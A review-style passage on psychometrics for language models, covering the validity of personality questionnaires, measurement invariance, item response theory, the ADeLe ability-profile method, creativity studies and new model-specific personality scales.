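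The team ran an exploratory factor analysis on 13 models, with mixed results. Over 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but under 45% did in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Mixtral still had excellent reliability and met the study's criteria for convergent and discriminant validity, so a model can evidently meet those criteria even when most items don't group as they do in people.

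The researchers also compared scores from the factor analysis with their simple averages. For GPT-4o, the two correlated at 0.71 across the five traits, and the researchers took this as evidence that the averages were adequate. But for extraversion alone the correlation was 0.41, and for Llama 2-Chat 70B it was only 0.19. The averages therefore represent some traits much better than others.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, argue that measurement invariance is too strict a requirement because human populations often fail to meet it. In one set of cross-country comparisons, fit for extraversion and openness was generally below 0.90. Full invariance was also hard to achieve in a study of a 120-item IPIP-NEO in 12 East Asian and Northern European countries, although partial adjustments still allowed useful comparisons. Bai and colleagues would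 prefer to track whether models are getting better at simulating people, rather than whether the models already match people.

This is a fair objection to treating one fit index as decisive, but it does not remove the difference that Sühr and colleagues found. In another of Bai and colleagues' examples, a questionnaire kept the same broad grouping of items across cultures, though it failed stricter tests. The 2023 models did not produce even that grouping. The argument also does not support the personality study's methods, because Bai and colleagues reject that kind of validity check too. They want to use models as stand-ins for people in social experiments, and they do not claim that models have personalities of their own.

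### Who is taking the test

A psychologist validates a test on a group of people and then uses it to describe one person. It is unclear what counts as the person when the test is given to a language model. In the personality study, each respondent is a persona within one model. Meyer and colleagues, and Zierahn and colleagues, instead treat each model as one respondent.

Results can differ greatly depending on whether the respondents are personas played by one model or whole models. For GPT-4o's personas, the IPIP-NEO extraversion items correlate at about 0.35 on average. When Meyer and colleagues used whole models as respondents, the average correlation between items on balanced measures fell to near zero. Both findings can hold, just as an actor might play 50 characters consistently enough for a questionnaire to tell them apart, even if it could reveal little about how the actor differs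 from other actors.

Zierahn and colleagues' study shows the same contrast. It covered 244 models from 49 families, and differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores. Across the models, four of the five traits merged, with correlations of at least 0.92. In the personality study, the correlation between different traits across GPT-4o's personas averaged 0.42. The two figures come from different analyses, but the gap is large. GPT-4o can portray someone who is extraverted but disagreeable, while the models show little sign of differing from one another in such specific ways.

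The 3% may partly reflect real similarity between the models, since developers train them on similar text and towards similar goals. A good thermometer would also give nearly identical readings in 244 rooms at the same temperature. But similarity is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the human raters in Contreras's study could detect differences between models' replies, although Contreras measured qualities other than the Big Five.

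Meyer and colleagues argue that a model's default behaviour matters most because most users encounter it. This is a good reason to test models without personas, but it does not settle what counts as an individual. A company may give the same model a different persona in each product, in which case the persona may be more useful to assess.

The framework paper suggests comparing the variance in an AI system's scores with the variance found in humans. It would be reasonable to treat a model as an individual if its answers varied about as much as one person's do from day to day, and as a population if they varied as much as answers across a group of people. The comparison would have to use the model without personas, because researchers largely determine the variance when they choose the persona descriptions.

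## The case for new tests built with psychometric methods

People who reject giving human questionnaires to language models can still use psychometric methods to make new tests. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the framework paper that Sun helped to supervise, proposed doing this to improve on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that give a model a percentage score. One benchmark, BIG-Bench, has over 200 tasks, some of them medical, but a model used as a medical assistant will meet cases that none of them covers. Wang and colleagues proposed measuring constructs such as clinical reasoning, which affect performance on many tasks, including new ones.

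### Two warnings and three stages

Wang and colleagues warn that a human test may be unreliable for a model. Rewording the items of a personality questionnaire without changing their meaning, or reversing their order, has little effect on people's answers but can substantially alter a model's.

They also warn that an indicator of a construct in people may not indicate it in a machine. Psychologists treat processing speed as a sign of intelligence because people who think quickly tend to have high ability. Small language models usually run faster than large ones, but that does not make them more intelligent. Repeating a test can reveal unstable answers but not a misleading indicator, because a model may run at the same speed every time.

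The two projects were on good terms. Wang and colleagues thank Serapio-García for comments on early versions of their paper.

Their framework has three stages, starting with identifying the constructs. Experts can agree on a definition, or researchers can look for patterns in data. For example, experts might drop awareness of one's own emotions from the definition of emotional intelligence and keep the ability to recognise and respond to other people's. In an example of the second approach, an earlier factor analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks had found three constructs: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

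In the next stage, measurement, performance on each item should depend on the intended construct and as little as possible on anything else. A test of communication skills, for example, should not reward spatial reasoning. Items can be abstract, such as continuing a number series, or simulate a real situation.

The last stage is to validate the test with the same kinds of evidence that psychologists require of human tests. A communication test for a medical assistant, for example, should give consistent scores and predict an outcome such as user satisfaction. Wang and colleagues did not build such a test, so their paper proposes a plan without evidence that it works.

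### Item response theory

Most benchmarks simply add up correct answers, so an easy item counts as much as a hard one. Wang and colleagues recommend item response theory, which places the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers on the same scale. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. With $a = 1$, a model with an ability of 1 passes an item of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and an item of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Raising $a$ to 2 widens the gap between the two items to 88% and 12%.

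Because the scale takes difficulty into account, two models can answer different questions and get scores that can be compared. Developers could then retire questions that have leaked into training data and still compare new models with old ones. A computer could also choose each question to suit the model's estimated ability, which would make the test shorter.

Wang and colleagues suggest checking for differential item functioning when comparing models with people. An item shows this when test-takers from two groups have the same ability but different chances of answering correctly. For example, an item about counting letters in a word might have a difficulty of −1 for people and 2 for models. A person with an ability of 1 would then answer it correctly 88% of the time, and an equally able model 27% of the time. The check tests measurement invariance one item at a time, and researchers could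 drop the items that fail.

Researchers usually match people and models on ability by using the rest of the test, so the check can detect an item that behaves differently from the others but not a difference shared by all of them. If every item were harder for models by the same amount, the models would look less able.

### Medical exams and creativity tasks

An ability test is scored against correct answers or by independent judges, so it does not rely on a model's description of itself. It can still mislead when researchers interpret the score as they would a person's. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier research in which GPT-4 passed Japan's national medical licensing exam, but language models sometimes endorsed choices that doctors must strictly avoid. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How psychometrics can enhance AI healthcare evaluation* (2025)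 gives the example of euthanasia, which is illegal in Japan.

A pass mark is useful for human candidates because people who know enough to pass seldom make such mistakes. It is less informative about a model, which may know enough to pass and still make them. This is the same problem of a misleading indicator as in the processing speed example, but the consequences are more serious.

Sun, Gibbons and their co-authors would add tests of constructs that an exam doesn't measure. Researchers could measure a chatbot's empathy, for instance, by having it talk to an actor playing someone who has just received tragic news. The paper is a viewpoint, and they do not try this out in it. They also do not abandon human assessment. One of their examples is a Google medical system that researchers rated partly on criteria from the UK's test of doctors' clinical skills.

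Sun's work on creativity relies on a human test more directly. In *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave five models from 2023 the same 13 tasks that 467 applicants had completed when applying to a master's programme in China. Several tasks followed examples from PISA, the international school assessment. Judges scored the answers without knowing their source, and the models ranked, on average, at the 46th percentile of the applicants. The models did best at problem solving (59th percentile) and worst at creative writing (25th).

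The study's best-known result is that ten answers from one model equal the work of 8 to 10 people. The researchers combined ten model answers with those of randomly chosen applicants, and increased the number of applicants until each side supplied half of the ten best answers. If a model's answers were as good as people's, ten of them would equal ten people, so the result means that one model answer was about as good as one person's. A user can also easily ask a model for more answers.

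The warning about indicators applies to two tasks in which applicants had five minutes to list ideas. They produced 3.68 valid ideas on average, while the models produced 8.85. We can learn something about a person's fluency from the number of ideas they list in five minutes, but little about a system that writes a page in seconds. The researchers mainly compared the quality of ideas, which avoids this problem except when they scored only the best idea in each list, because a longer list has more chances to contain a good one. GPT-4 beat the applicants on both tasks when only the best idea counted.

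Newer models have outscored people. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), on which Sun is a corresponding author, compared 4,541 ideas from teams of models with 341 from human teams on six problems. Human raters, again unaware of the source, scored the models' ideas 1.5 standard deviations higher for creativity. The models' ideas were more novel and about equally useful.

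Both studies measure models against human standards. But it takes much less evidence to show that people rate a model's ideas highly than to show that the model has the trait psychologists call creativity.

### Ability profiles

ADeLe, which predicts whether a model will succeed at a particular question, is the most developed example of Sun's co-authored work on new tests. Sun is one of the preprint's 25 authors (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025). *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026).

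Zhou and colleagues began by writing 18 scales to rate how much a question demands. Most of the scales cover either an ability, such as logical reasoning, or an area of knowledge. Each runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

The researchers gave the questions to 15 models and estimated 18 abilities for each one. An ability of 4.3 in natural science means that the model correctly answers about half the questions that demand level 4.3 in natural science, as long as none of their other demands is higher. The 18 numbers form the model's ability profile. In a simplified case with four abilities, a model with the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because the question demands level 4 in the second ability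 and the model is only at level 2.

ADeLe addresses two weaknesses of item response theory. Researchers normally estimate an item's difficulty from the answers of earlier test-takers, so they cannot predict performance on a question that nobody has tried. ADeLe needs only a description of what the question demands. Item response theory also estimates ability relative to a group of test-takers, so the results can shift when researchers add new models to the group. ADeLe estimates each model's profile from that model's answers alone.

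Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions with AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model answers correctly than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. ADeLe averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model that the team had trained to predict success from the text of the questions matched ADeLe on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new ones.

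Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is probably too high. In the preprint, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and the AUROC on new tasks is 0.85. AUROC is also not the percentage of predictions that are correct.

ADeLe still takes some questions from law school and graduate admissions tests and a civil service exam, and its list of abilities draws on human psychology as well as research into animals and AI. But the researchers left out human constructs that they thought revealed little about AI, including processing speed, and did not score models against human averages.

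ADeLe also has gaps. Only about 300 questions were informative about understanding other minds, and the best models still often succeeded at the highest level, so today's stronger models would need harder questions. More importantly for the debate about personality, ADeLe predicts only whether a model can do something, so it does not show whether a chatbot that can stay polite will do so.

### The charge of "ontological error"

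*Position*, which Tom Sühr and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in May 2026, makes a blunter case for new tests. They call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait without revalidating the test for models. Similarly, a heart rate monitor attached to a robot arm might display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean it had died.

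Sühr and colleagues argue that similar average scores are weak evidence of similar personalities. In one human sample, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model that gave the same answer to every item of a balanced questionnaire would also score near the middle, so a good study needs to test a prediction that could more easily fail.

The researchers illustrate the problem with a questionnaire item about being inventive. In a sample of 470 people, open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers to this item. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same questionnaire 100 times, open-mindedness explained about 6%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first reflects differences among people and the second reflects random variation in one model. One person who took the test 100 times might not show the usual pattern either.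 The group's earlier tests with personas, which also failed to reproduce the human structure, are better evidence of the problem.

*Position* leaves several problems open. Researchers must decide whether a model counts as an individual or a population, and what a representative sample of models would be when thousands of them derive from a few originals. They also need constructs that distinguish models usefully, which human constructs such as anxiety may not do, and tests that remain valid as models change quickly. ADeLe partly addresses the last problem for abilities, since its scales do not depend on a particular group of models.

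In their paper's title, Sühr and colleagues tell researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests, but their argument allows for a human test that someone has revalidated for models. Wang and colleagues hold a similar view and expect to need new tests as well as adapted human ones. Both groups want to keep psychometric methods. They disagree with the personality study largely over how much evidence revalidation takes, and Sühr and colleagues insist on measurement invariance before anyone compares a model's score with a person's.

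### What tests made for models have shown

Rewriting human items for language models can improve content validity, which is how well the items suit and cover what they should measure. Zierahn and colleagues assessed the content validity of five Big Five questionnaires and found it sufficient for items adapted for language models but not for the original human items. Even the best questionnaire barely distinguished between models, however, so suitable wording was not enough to produce a useful test.

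Contreras went further and dropped the Big Five. He took 12 kinds of behaviour from research on AI safety and evaluation, and wrote 20 statements and five multiple-choice scenarios for each. A factor analysis of the answers to the statements produced his five scales: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The same five appeared when he split the data in half, and none had a statistically reliable correlation with a Big Five trait.

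The new scales still had familiar problems. The five-factor model's comparative fit index was 0.65, far below the 0.95 that Sühr and colleagues had required of the Big Five, although Contreras argues that with only 25 models, replication matters more than this index. A model's apparent character also depended heavily on the format of the question. Statements and scenarios about the same behaviour ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

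The scales failed to predict the models' behaviour. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but raters rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Even the verbosity scale, the most successful one, did not predict how many words a model wrote (r = 0.12).

Contreras found that, for responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A developer who validated the test with AI judges alone might have concluded that the scale worked. The difference between the two correlations was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), so it needs replication.

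### Old objections to new tests

A test written for models avoids the objection that its items assume the respondent lives a human life, but the other objections still apply. A model can agree too readily with a new item, give the answer that makes it look good, or change its answer when the format changes. Contreras suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match, and new items would not prevent that.

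His result also casts doubt on the idea that human constructs are the main problem. If they were, replacing them should have narrowed the gap between self-report and behaviour. ADeLe, by contrast, makes useful predictions using some questions from human exams and several abilities borrowed from human psychology. A model's performance on a test seems to be a better guide than its descriptions of itself, whether the test was designed for humans or for models. The comparison is imperfect, because predicting correct answers from other correct answers is easier than predicting how a model will behave in conversation.

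A personality test based on behaviour would replace the questionnaire with samples of conversation and have people rate them. In Contreras's data, models received a median of 37 ratings each, and the reliability of a model's average rating ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 across the five scales. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a reliability of 0.80 would take roughly 90 ratings per model for guardedness and over 300 for deference or verbosity. Developers would have to repeat the work for each new model, and perhaps for each persona they give it.
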